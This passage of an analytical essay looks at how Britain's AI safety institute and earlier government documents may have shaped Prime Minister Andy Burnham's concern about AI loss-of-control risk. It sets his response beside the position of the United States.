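Britain may have worried more to begin with. Its National AI Strategy of 2021, published two years before the institute existed, said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of AGI that did not share human aims. In a paper for the 2023 summit, the government wrote that it could not rule out an existential threat from future AI, though many experts thought one highly unlikely. Sunak then founded the institute after hearing directly from worried executives. De Zoete, who now helps run it, was his AI adviser at the time. The government may have hired people who shared its concern and then repeated it in their advice.

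Burnham's case suggests that the institute also had some influence of its own. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it took both the letter and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get him "truly exercised". The two came within about a week of each other, so the letter's effect can't be separated from the attack's. Burnham had also acknowledged AI's "risks to national security" in September, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, and the extra money came a month before the letter. Still, he inherited an organization that could brief him on loss of control using three years of its own test results.

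Comparing two countries can't settle the question, particularly when they differ in so many other ways. The United States has most of the leading AI companies and a direct rivalry with China, so it would lose more from a slowdown. Britain gains influence by acting as a neutral tester and will lead the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants an AI agreement to be the main result of that presidency. He had political reasons to publicize his officials' warning, while an American official who wrote the same letter would have had to send it to Trump, who had less reason to publicize it.
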